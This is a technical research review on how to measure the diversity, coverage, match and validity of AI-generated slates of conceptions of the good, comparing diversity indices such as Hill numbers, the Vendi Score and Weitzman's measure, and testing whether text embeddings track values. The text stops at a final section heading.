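# Measuring the diversity and coverage of AI-generated slates of conceptions of the good

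## What is a diverse slate of conceptions of the good?

A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life or a society go well, and why. The term is from political philosophy, and its best-known definition is John Rawls's. *Justice As Fairness* (Rawls, 1985) defines a conception of the good as normally containing a scheme of final ends, which are things a person wants for their own sake, along with attachments to other people and loyalties to groups, whose flourishing becomes part of the person's own good. It also includes a religious, philosophical or moral view of our relation to the world, which gives those ends and attachments their significance. Rawls assumed that citizens of a democracy hold many such conceptions, some of which directly conflict, and that people can form, revise and pursue their own.

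When measuring conceptions of the good, it is easiest to miss the view of our relation to the world. Suppose two women each look after an ageing father. One does so because she believes God commands children to honour their parents, and the other because she thinks close affection makes a life worth having. Diaries of their days might read the same, but the women have different conceptions of the good because their reasons differ.

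*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. Those papers rely heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person picked.

### From a prompt to a slate

A language model given a prompt such as "Describe four different visions of a good society, and say what each one holds to be good" returns four short texts, each describing a conception of the good. Each text is a vision, and the four together are a slate. A vision's outlook is what it holds to be good and why. Differences that leave the outlook unchanged, such as changes to the setting, the characters' names, the style or the wording, are surface variation.

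Two invented slates show how far apart outlook and surface can be.

| Vision | Slate A | Slate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fishing village. Crews set their own hours, mend nets with old friends, carve their own boats and leave the spawning grounds alone. | Life in the town is good because its people enjoy their days and feel little pain. |
| 2 | An orbital station. Residents choose their own projects, eat with friends, compose music and tend a forest under glass. | Life in the town is good because its people get what they most want. |
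| 3 | A mountain farm. Each household runs its own affairs, neighbours visit daily, everyone has a craft and the high meadows stay wild. | Life in the town is good because its people obey God. |
| 4 | A megacity. People pick their own way of living, friends share a stairwell, studios fill the old offices and rivers run clean. | Life in the town is good because its people develop the highest human abilities. |

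Slate B is more diverse than Slate A, though it is duller and more repetitive to read. It contains four outlooks, while Slate A's four visions all rest on autonomy, friendship, creative work and care for nature, so they present one outlook in four settings. A strict reader might count more than one outlook in Slate A, because the mountain farm gives nature more weight than the megacity does. Any count depends on a judgment about how large a shift in emphasis makes a new outlook.

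Slate A also shows that a slate can consist of pluralist visions without being diverse. Philosophers distinguish value monism, the view that a single value explains the worth of everything, from value pluralism, the view that several things are good in themselves. Every vision in slate A is pluralist, since each names four goods, but the slate is not diverse because all four visions name the same goods.

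Rawls distinguished conceptions of the good from principles of justice, which govern institutions. Two visions of a good society can differ on property or voting but share the same view of what makes life worth living. The institutional difference counts as a difference in conceptions of the good only if the institution is valued for its own sake in one of the visions, or is wanted for a different reason.

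### Who would use one

One use of a diverse slate is to help people decide what they want from an AI system. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, and that users and communities should decide what flourishing means. It warns that a system with hidden normative beliefs could push people toward a limited set of values while presenting this as benevolent. Slate A would do something similar to a person who trusted it, because she would end up with the same outlook whether she chose the village or the station.

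Researchers who collect data on human preferences face a similar problem. Usually, a model writes several answers and people choose their favorite. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, people's choices cannot show that anyone wanted one that affirmed their faith.

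Philosophical choice procedures likewise depend on the options they offer. In Rawls's best-known thought experiment, people who know nothing about their own place in society choose principles of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains, it would be unrealistic to expect them to invent principles, so Rawls gives them a list to choose from.

Agreement among AI agents can also mean little. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which examines simulated deliberation among language models, points out that when a smooth discussion ends in consensus, the positions may never have differed meaningfully. Scenario planning, in which organisations prepare for several possible futures, has a similar problem. According to *Polyscene* (2026), a typical workshop produces three to five narratives, and anchoring pulls each of them toward the first assumption the participants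 encountered.

### Four properties of a slate

People use the word "diverse" for at least four things. Diversity in the narrow sense is how much the items in a slate differ from one another, and a researcher can score it from the texts alone. Coverage is the share of an outside reference set that at least one item represents. The reference set might consist of survey answers, texts that people wrote or a philosopher's list of theories. Match compares how often each outlook appears in the slate with how common it is in some population. Validity is whether each item states a view that people hold or could defend.

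A slate can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. A slate whose items identified the good with pleasure, symmetry and silence would be very diverse, but most of its items would be invalid. If seven people in ten share an outlook, a ten-item slate that matched the population would contain that outlook seven times and score poorly on diversity.

Much of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for what they call pluralistic alignment. They define three kinds of pluralism:

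- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name adapts a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A reasonable answer is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one that significant swaths of the population would accept.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully follows a perspective when someone specifies it.
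- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Overton pluralism corresponds to coverage and validity together, and distributional pluralism corresponds to match. Steerable pluralism describes a model more than a slate, but slate B depends on it, because a model that has to locate the good in obedience to God must develop that view fully, without giving autonomy as the real reason. None of the definitions requires the items to differ by any particular amount, so diversity within the slate needs its own measure.

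Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of literature up to October 2026, turn the Overton idea into two fractions. Both start from the outlooks that the slate and the reference set have in common:

Coverage = outlooks in common ÷ all outlooks in the reference set

Validity = outlooks in common ÷ all outlooks in the slate

Suppose a reference set of ten outlooks includes all four from slate B and the mixed outlook of slate A. Slate B has a coverage of 4/10 and a validity of 4/4. For slate A, the researcher must first remove duplicates, as Wu and Bodhwani advise. This leaves one outlook, with a coverage of 1/10 and a validity of 1/1, so validity alone would not separate the two slates. Four visions with one outlook each can cover at most 40% of this reference set, so a coverage score means little without the length of the slate and the size of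 the reference set.

Match needs a different measure, commonly total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, which suggests a close match, but the model has dropped an answer that 10% of the group gave. A slate built to match a population could lose a minority conception of the good in the same way.

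### Whose views form the reference

Coverage, match and validity all depend on whose views the researcher compares the slate with. Wu and Bodhwani separate this question from what the model should do, and distinguish three answers: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. The choice can completely change the result. In one of their hypothetical examples, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The model is exactly right about the population as a whole, where 50% favour the option, but off by 60 percentage points for each group.

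A slate of conceptions of the good might cover most of what a country's adults believe but almost none of the disagreements within one religious community. Even with a wider reference, somebody still has to decide [which views deserve a place](#).

The purpose of the slate should guide these decisions. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) adopts the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar's point that the reasons for valuing diversity determine which measures of it are adequate. Someone looking for a way to live probably cares most about coverage and does not need popular outlooks to appear more often. A researcher who uses a model to simulate public opinion needs the slate to match the distribution of views in the population.

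### Embeddings, clusters and judges

Nearly every automatic score for a slate relies on one of a few tools. The most common is the text embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If one vision has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and another has (0.6, 0.8), each can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For arrows of length 1, it is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, here 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. For arrows of other lengths, the sum is divided by both lengths. A third vision at (0.6, −0.8) has a similarity of 0 with the first because their arrows are at right angles.

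Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which deals with reasoning problems, measures semantic diversity as the average distance over all pairs of responses. For a slate of four visions, this would be the average of six distances.

Clustering sorts texts into groups. A simple method joins any two texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, until no more joins are possible. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a similar way to find the range of reasonable answers, which is to survey a population and group the replies by similarity of meaning. A group is a mode when the visions in it count as versions of one outlook. A threshold that is too low merges rival outlooks, and one that is too high splits a single outlook.

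Embeddings also respond to more than values. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that embedding similarity can conflate wording with meaning, and that similarity scores depend on the embedding model and the threshold. In its pools of 990 ideas, a threshold method rated 98.8% of human ideas and 47.8% of GPT-4o's as unique, a ratio of about two to one. A score based on average similarity gave the same pools 11.6 and 6.9, a ratio of about 1.7 to one. The references to fish, orbits and meadows in slate A could easily make its visions score as less similar, while the shared phrasing in slate B makes its visions score as more similar.

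An LLM judge is a language model that rates, compares or groups texts in place of human raters. The researcher gives it the texts and an instruction, such as to decide whether two visions give the same reason why life is good. This is an advantage over cosine similarity, because the instruction can tell the judge to compare outlooks and ignore settings. But the judge also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues built one from GPT-4o to decide which of two responses better fits a given value, and it agreed with the labels on 80% to 91% of their test responses. People had curated those responses to represent opposing values, so subtler cases may well be harder. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking judges against human assessments, particularly for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

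### Direct evidence

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have scored slates of conceptions of the good. In the closest work, Zhang and colleagues scored sets of four answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing, using two dimensions from research on global values. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. They measured coverage of a value as the share of sets in which at least one answer expressed it.

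When the researchers sampled each answer independently, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values across 21 models. They then asked a single model for the whole set with a prompt that named no particular value, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. A model that writes all four answers together can adjust the later ones to the earlier ones, which is impossible when each is sampled independently. But about four sets in ten still had no traditional answer. The result supports asking for visions together, though travel advice is very different from a conception of the good, and two broad dimensions would not distinguish most of the visions in slate B from one another.

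Other studies measure the coverage of opinions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes several, including OvertonBench, which uses human judgments to test how many viewpoints a model represents, and PluralEval, which groups opinions from public discussions and has a model judge which of these groups a response expresses. An earlier study, *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023), had a more encouraging result. It repeatedly prompted models for more opinions on social norms and argumentative texts, and found that their maximum diversity was on par with that of humans.

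Questionnaires give a less direct reason to expect slates like A. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) put 42 questions about reality, human nature and morality to eight models, which agreed on around half of the 119 possible positions. The shared positions included cooperation and harmony with nature, while a transcendent source of morality was among the main points of disagreement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise found that models' value profiles are closer together than those of any human population it compared. Both results describe the answers models give by default, so they do not show what a model can write when someone asks for a different view. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have information about other values but do not express them unprompted.

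## How is the diversity of a set turned into a number?

Suppose a researcher has a similarity score between 0 and 1 for every pair of visions in a slate, perhaps from an embedding model or an LLM judge. Whether these scores reflect how similar the visions' values are is a separate problem. A slate of four visions has six scores, and ecologists, economists and computer scientists have proposed many ways to combine such scores into a single number.

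This section uses the two slates from the previous section as a running example, with an invented similarity of 0.4 for every pair in slate A and 0.8 for every pair in slate B. The distances (1 minus similarity) are therefore 0.6 and 0.2. These figures wrongly make slate A look more diverse than slate B, as an embedding model might if it responded to setting and phrasing, and no formula applied to them can correct that mistake.

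### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) compared how different disciplines use the word "diversity" and found the same three properties in all of them. Variety is how many types of thing a set contains, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those types, and disparity is how much the types differ. An ecological community with twenty beetle species has more variety than one with a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but most people would call it less diverse because its disparity is lower.

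If each vision counts as its own type, slates A and B have the same variety and balance and differ only in disparity. Slate A's variety drops to one if each outlook counts as a type instead. Stirling points out that disparity comes first because we must decide how different two things have to be to belong to separate types before we can count the types.

His formula combines all three properties:

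D = sum over all pairs of dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between types i and j, and pᵢ is the share of the set that belongs to type i. In slate A each share is 1/4, so D is 6 × 0.6 × 1/16 = 0.225. In slate B, D is 0.075. Stirling presents D as one possible index and adds an exponent to the distances and another to the shares, so that people who disagree about the importance of disparity or balance can see how much their disagreement affects the result.

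### Scores built from distances

The simplest scores drop the shares and treat every vision as one item. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, used several of them on pools of 150 model-written slogans, short stories and uses for everyday objects. For a slate of n visions, the main ones are:

- Mean pairwise distance = sum of the distances over all pairs ÷ (n(n − 1)/2).
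- Mean nearest-neighbour distance = the distance from each vision to the one most like it, averaged over the n visions.
- Minimum-spanning-tree length = the total length of the shortest set of links that joins all the visions together. Ibrahim and colleagues divide it by the number of links, n − 1.

With equal distances, as in slates A and B, all three averages are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. They can differ when the visions cluster. Suppose four visions form two identical pairs, with a distance of 1 between the pairs. Four of the six distances are 1 and two are 0, so the mean is 0.67. Four visions that each lie 0.67 from all the others have the same mean, although none of them is redundant. Nearest-neighbour distance is 0 for the two pairs and 0.67 for the evenly spaced four, but it is also 0 for four identical visions. The tree length is 0 for four identical visions, 1 for the two pairs and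 2 for the evenly spaced four, so it reflects both the duplication within pairs and the distance between them.

A mean distance is also hard to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked models to make each response stand out from others that might be written for the same task, the mean rose by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model. It is hard to tell from that number alone whether the increase is large, and the scale is compressed at the top. If a large set splits evenly into wholly different groups, the average distance between two items drawn at random is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of groups adds half as much as the one before.

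### Effective numbers

Ecologists avoid this compression by converting scores into effective numbers. A slate with an effective number of 3 is as diverse as three equally common, wholly different items. The standard family is the Hill numbers, which use only the shares of each type:

Hill number of order q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q sets how much weight common types get. For example, a slate of ten visions might have seven that share an outlook and three that each have their own. Order 0 counts the outlooks regardless of their shares and gives 4. Order 1 is defined as a limit, because the formula would divide by zero, and gives 2.56. Order 2 gives 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.92. Infinite order depends only on the largest share and gives 1/0.7 = 1.43.

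Hill numbers treat any two types as wholly different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, removed that assumption. They first work out how ordinary each item is, meaning its average similarity to an item drawn at random from the set, itself included. In slate A, every vision has an ordinariness of (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.55. In slate B it is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.85. With oᵢ for the ordinariness of item i, their formula is:

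Diversity of order q = (p₁ × o₁^(q − 1) + p₂ × o₂^(q − 1) + …)^(1/(1 − q))

At order 2 this is 1 divided by the average ordinariness. In each of our slates, all four visions are equally ordinary, so every order gives 1/0.55 = 1.82 for slate A and 1/0.85 = 1.18 for slate B.

Accounting for similarity between species can reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed a count of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest. The canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order when they treated all species as completely different. But when they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus.

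They also list properties that any such measure should have. A set of equally common, wholly different types must score the number of types it contains. Combining several equally large and equally diverse sets that have nothing in common must multiply the score of one set by the number of sets. Raising the similarities between types must lower the score. Merging two identical types into one, with their shares added together, must leave the score unchanged.

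The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed for machine learning, is also an effective number. The calculation starts from a square table of the similarities, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The next step is to find the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the slate lies along each of n directions at right angles to one another. They add up to 1, so they can stand in for shares in the Hill number of order 1:

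Vendi Score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …))

For slate A, one direction represents what all four visions have in common, and its eigenvalue is (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.55. Three more directions represent the ways they differ, each with an eigenvalue of (1 − 0.4)/4 = 0.15. The sum in the formula is 0.329 + 3 × 0.285 = 1.183, so the score is exp(1.183) = 3.26. Slate B has one eigenvalue of 0.85 and three of 0.05, so the sum is 0.587 and the score is 1.80.

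### Why two effective numbers disagree

The same six similarities give slate A an effective number of 1.82 or 3.26 visions, depending on which score is used. Both figures are valid because an effective number only has to equal n when the n items have nothing in common and 1 when they are all identical. This requirement doesn't determine how fast the score should fall between n and 1 as the items become more similar.

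Part of the gap between the two measures remains when both use order 2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to other orders, as with Hill numbers. At order 2, Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 1 divided by the mean similarity, including each vision's similarity to itself, while the Vendi Score is 1 divided by the mean *squared* similarity. Squaring turns 0.4 into 0.16, so a moderate resemblance counts for much less, and slate A scores 2.70. The rest of the gap comes from moving from order 2 to order 1, which gives more weight to the three small eigenvalues.

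Friedman and Dieng argue that the Vendi Score is better than Leinster and Cobbold's measure because it accounts for how features combine. Suppose each vision is either religious or secular, and either communal or individualist. Two visions have a similarity of 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one and 0 if they match on neither. One slate contains all four combinations. Another contains two copies of the religious communal vision and two of the secular individualist one. The average similarity is 0.5 in both slates, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives each a score of 2. The Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first and 2 for the second, which is surely the better answer.

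But the Vendi Score also rises as near-copies are added to a slate. If slate B grew from four visions to twenty, all still 0.8 similar to one another, its Vendi Score would rise from 1.80 to 2.85, and would keep rising without limit as more were added. Leinster and Cobbold's measure would rise only from 1.18 to 1.23 and could never pass 1/0.8 = 1.25. A claim such as "this slate contains three effective outlooks" is therefore meaningless without the name of the measure, its order, the source of the similarities and the length of the slate.

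### Economists' theories

Economists came to the subject through conservation, where a limited budget forces a choice between species. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds up the diversity of a set from pairwise distances, one item at a time. The distance from an item to a set is its distance to the nearest member. The diversity V of a set is then:

V(set) = the largest value, over all items i, of V(set without i) + distance from i to the rest

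A single item has a fixed starting value. In slate A, each vision after the first adds 0.6, so the slate is worth 1.8 more than a single vision, while slate B is worth only 0.6 more. These increases equal the length of each slate's minimum spanning tree. In general the increase can be larger than the tree's length, because Weitzman's measure uses the order of items that gives the highest total, and the tree corresponds to the order that gives the lowest.

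Weitzman's *What to Preserve* (1993) applies his diversity formula to genetic distances between the world's fifteen species of crane. The Eurasian and hooded cranes are only 7 units apart, while the black crowned crane is 336 from the Eurasian and 388 from the hooded. If the set contains only the Eurasian crane, adding the hooded crane increases diversity by 7. If the set also contains the black crowned crane, adding the hooded crane increases diversity from 336 to 395, a gain of 59. An item should not add more diversity because the set it joins is larger, and Nehring and Puppe's *Diversity* criticises Weitzman's general formula for allowing this.

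Their own theory, first published in 2002, starts from attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's diversity is the total weight of the attributes found in at least one of its items, counting each attribute once. A new item therefore adds only the weight of attributes the set lacks, so it never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it.

To measure diversity by attributes, the researcher has to state which attributes matter. If the attributes are the goods that a vision names, each with a weight of 1, slate A scores 4, for autonomy, friendship, creative work and care for nature. Slate B also scores 4, because it names the same number of goods. However, slate A's first vision scores 4 on its own and the other three add nothing, while each vision in slate B adds 1. If the attributes are instead whole outlooks, slate A scores 1 and slate B scores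 4.

Nehring and Puppe also show that pairwise distances can miss something important. Their example uses strings of four binary digits, which here can record whether a vision values faith, nature, achievement and family, in that order. One slate contains 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110. Another replaces 0110 with 1001. Within each slate, every pair of visions differs in exactly two digits. If similarities are computed by counting those differences, the mean distance, the tree length, the Vendi Score and Weitzman's measure are the same for both slates, as is any other measure based only on pairwise distances. Yet no vision in the second slate values nature, while the first slate has, for each of the four, at least one vision that values it and one that doesn't.

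A separate line of work in economics measures freedom of choice, and its best-known result ignores how similar the options are. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that the only ranking of sets that satisfies three plausible axioms is by the number of options they contain. The axioms are that any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, and that adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom.

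Slates A and B tie at four under this rule. The third axiom is the doubtful one. A slate with only the fishing village and a slate with only the town that obeys God offer equal freedom, because neither leaves any choice. The axiom implies that the two slates remain equal if the orbital station is added to both, even though the station shares an outlook with the village and not with the town. Nehring and Puppe recount that Pattanaik and Xu later proposed dividing the options into as few groups as possible, with all members of a group similar to one another, and counting the groups. This is close to counting modes.

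### The duplication test

Adding a copy of an item to a set is a quick way to see how a diversity score behaves. If a set contains two wholly different visions, at a distance of 1, adding an exact copy of one of them gives three pairs, with distances of 1, 1 and 0.

| Score | Slate A | Slate B | Two different visions | The two plus a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
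| Mean pairwise distance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Minimum-spanning-tree length | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | 1.82 | 1.18 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Vendi Score | 3.26 | 1.80 | 2 | 1.89 |
| Weitzman's measure, above a single vision | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of distances doubles, so a model could raise its score by repeating itself, which rules the sum out for slates of varying length. The other scores either fall or stay the same. Nehring and Puppe trace this difference to two conceptions of diversity. In the absolute conception, diversity is the richness of what exists, which copies don't reduce. In the relative conception, it is heterogeneity, so diversity falls as copies make the set more uniform.

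Friedman and Dieng prove that the Vendi Score stays the same when two identical items are merged and their shares are added together, a property like Leinster and Cobbold's for identical species. The score can still fall when a copy is added, because the copy changes the shares. Two visions plus a copy of one are equivalent to two visions with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which is less balanced than half and half. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, adopt a stricter axiom, the twin property, which requires the score to stay the same when an exact duplicate is added. The version of their score that they mainly use is a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths in the minimum spanning tree, so a copy leaves it unchanged by adding only a link of length 0.

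The right way to treat copies depends on how people read the slate. If they read every vision before choosing, a copy only takes up their time, so the absolute conception fits. But copies may make people who read only a few visions miss a rare outlook. Nehring and Puppe model this second case by drawing items at random, with replacement, and averaging the diversity of the items drawn. With two draws from a slate of two different visions, a reader sees 1.5 outlooks on average. Adding a copy of one vision lowers this to 1.44. If nine visions in ten share an outlook, the average is only 1.18.

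For a slate that people read in full, scores that ignore exact copies seem right in principle, but they handle near-copies badly, and models produce near-copies more often than exact ones. On Weitzman's measure, twenty visions at a distance of 0.2 from one another score 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 more than a single vision, while four wholly different visions score only 3 more. Tree length also ranks the twenty near-copies higher. Mean distance ranks the four different visions higher, at 1 against 0.2.

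The simplest remedy is to compare only slates of the same length. A copy then takes the place of a vision that could have added diversity, so even a score that ignores copies will be lower than it could have been. If lengths must vary, Leinster and Cobbold's measure is probably the safest of the effective numbers, because near-copies can hardly raise it.

It also makes sense to report more than one score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eleven diversity metrics in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* because they considered none complete by itself. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends a pair for generative models: a Vendi Score of small order, between 0.1 and 0.5, to measure diversity, and one of infinite order to detect duplication. In the duplication test, the infinite-order score falls from 2 to 1.5, a much clearer signal than the ordinary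 score's fall to 1.89. Small orders are less useful for a short slate. At order 0.1, slates A and B score 3.93 and 3.65 despite a large difference in similarity. For four or five visions, the ordinary Vendi Score and the nearest-neighbour distance would be a better pair, with all the pairwise similarities listed alongside, since there are only six or ten.

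## Do distances between text embeddings track differences in values?

A diversity formula uses whatever similarities it is given, and in many studies these come from a general-purpose embedding model. Such models are trained on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or two sentences with the same meaning. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and away from those of other texts, often ones picked at random. Two random texts are rarely about the same subject, so a model can get most training examples right from topic and vocabulary alone, without distinguishing which side of an argument a text is on. This works for search engines, because someone looking up abortion law may well want to read both sides.

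Embedding models can rate two texts as similar because they share a topic, even when they express opposite opinions. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) give an example in their title, *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*. Embedding models give these two sentences a high similarity because both are about a taste for the same food. They retrained a widely used model on debates from Kialo, a website where users post arguments for and against a claim, to move arguments on the same side closer together and opposing arguments further apart. They chose embeddings partly for speed. They estimate that the main alternative, running a classifier on every pair of texts, would take about 4.5 hours for 1,000 sentences, compared with 4.5 minutes for embeddings. The difference hardly matters for a slate of four visions, which has only six pairs.

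An older experiment suggests that embeddings are least informative about texts that express different opinions, which are the texts a diverse slate should contain. In *Measuring Similarity of Opinion-bearing Sentences*, Tay, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how similar the opinions were in 1,635 pairs of sentences from laptop and restaurant reviews. Similarities from the embedding model Sentence-BERT correlated with the ratings at 0.43 to 0.45. Among pairs that people considered broadly similar, the correlation was still about 0.4, but among broadly different pairs it was only 0.16 for laptops and 0.12 for restaurants. Splitting the data this way tends to lower any correlation, but that doesn't explain why it fell so much further for the different pairs. The similarity scores were useful for separating close matches from loose ones, but did little to distinguish somewhat different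 opinions from completely different ones.

### Preference and nuisance

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) report the most thorough test in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They study deliberation platforms, where people write opinions and vote on each other's. A good embedding for this purpose would place a statement closer to a person's own text the more that person agrees with it.

Their 11 datasets cover 1,462 participants and subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. Each test item is a triplet of a participant's own text (the anchor) and two statements, one of which the participant rated higher. A model gets the triplet right if it places the preferred statement closer to the anchor, so guessing would score 50%. The 25 existing models they tested scored between 53% and 65%. The model from Ghafouri and colleagues scored 58.5%, barely more than the 57.8% scored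 by the model it was based on.

These scores are above chance, and participants also approved of the fifth of statements closest to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant fifth. But people who agree with one another often use the same words, so closeness could predict approval without the model registering anyone's stance. To separate the two explanations, Blair and colleagues split the similarity score:

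Cosine similarity = preference part + nuisance part

The preference part comes from the few directions in the embedding space that encode stance and values on a topic, and the nuisance part comes from all the other directions, which encode things like style and wording. Cosine similarity gives both parts the same weight. Suppose the preferred statement scores 0.3 higher than the alternative on the preference part but 0.5 lower on the nuisance part. Its cosine similarity is then 0.2 lower, so the wrong statement ranks first. If the nuisance part had half the weight, that 0.5 gap would shrink to 0.25, and the preferred statement would score 0.05 higher overall.

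Blair and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts into 875 "hard triplets", in which the two parts conflict. In one, the anchor is an argument that something should be legal because "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free." The distractor changes "legal" to "illegal" and drops the "no". The match rewords the anchor's point that true freedom needs secular legislation. The embedding model sentence-T5-XL gave the distractor a similarity of 0.87 to the anchor and the match only 0.82.

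| Embedding model | Natural triplets | Hard triplets | Natural, after retraining | Hard, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |

Before retraining, the best of these four models did no better than guessing on the hard triplets, and the worst chose the distractor about 94% of the time. Blair and colleagues infer that the apparent preference signal on natural data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. That may be too strong, because failure on a hard triplet shows only that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict. The embedding could still contain a fair amount of information about stance.

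### Two remedies

The first remedy is to retrain the model on hard triplets. Blair and colleagues took 2,000 political and social issues and had one language model write opinions on them and another turn these opinions into matches and distractors. They prove that if the nuisance part favours the distractor on average, giving it any weight of at least 0 but less than 1 produces a lower expected error than cosine similarity, which gives it a weight of 1. Retraining should therefore push the model towards a lower weight. They stop training early because a model trained too long would start to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

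Training sentence-T5-XL on 750 triplets, which took less than 20 minutes on one processor, raised its accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3% to 80.0%. The conflict between stance and wording in the training triplets seems to account for much of the gain. When Blair and colleagues instead trained on triplets in which the match shared the anchor's vocabulary, accuracy on hard triplets reached only 59.3%. However, the same GPT-4o prompt produced the training and test triplets, so the model may partly have learned how GPT-4o rewrites text. The gains on natural triplets, between 0.8 and 3.4 percentage points, are a more realistic measure of the improvement.

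The second remedy leaves the embedding model unchanged and uses people's votes on one topic to learn which directions in the embedding predict agreement. It then measures distances using only about 20 of those directions. This projection raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy to 77.6% on natural triplets. It also reached 81.1% on hard triplets without training on any, so the embedding must already have contained information about stance. In the example about religion, the match now has a similarity of 0.99 and the distractor −0.74. The retrained model also gets that example right, but only by 0.81 to 0.79.

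Projection needs votes, but on average about 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough to make it more accurate than the retrained model, and its accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000. A researcher who wanted to score slates could plausibly collect that many judgments by asking people which of two visions they prefer.

It's less clear that either remedy would work for conceptions of the good. When Blair and colleagues selected issues for training, they filtered out abstract philosophy and questions of personal lifestyle, which make up much of a vision of a good life. Their distractors also reverse a stance, but most outlooks have no opposite. For example, pleasure and obedience to God are different accounts of why life is good, but neither negates the other.

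Votes also record what people endorse but not why. A hedonist and a devout Christian might both approve of the fishing village in slate A, the hedonist because the villagers enjoy their days and the Christian because they look after creation. A projection trained on such votes could place the two outlooks close together. The retrained model has a related weakness. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 913 of the model's remaining errors, and GPT-4o attributed 61% to surface similarity and 17% to subtle distinctions between values.

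An embedding model that ranks texts correctly may still measure the distances between them poorly. A triplet only tests which of two statements is closer to a third, but the Vendi Score and most other diversity scores depend on the actual similarities. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown absolute distances to be calibrated, but they offer some indirect evidence from surveys in which people rated statements from 0 to 6. In one survey on abortion, the correlation between similarity and rating rose from 0.42 with the original model to 0.54 after retraining and 0.72 after projection.

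### Where embeddings agree with people

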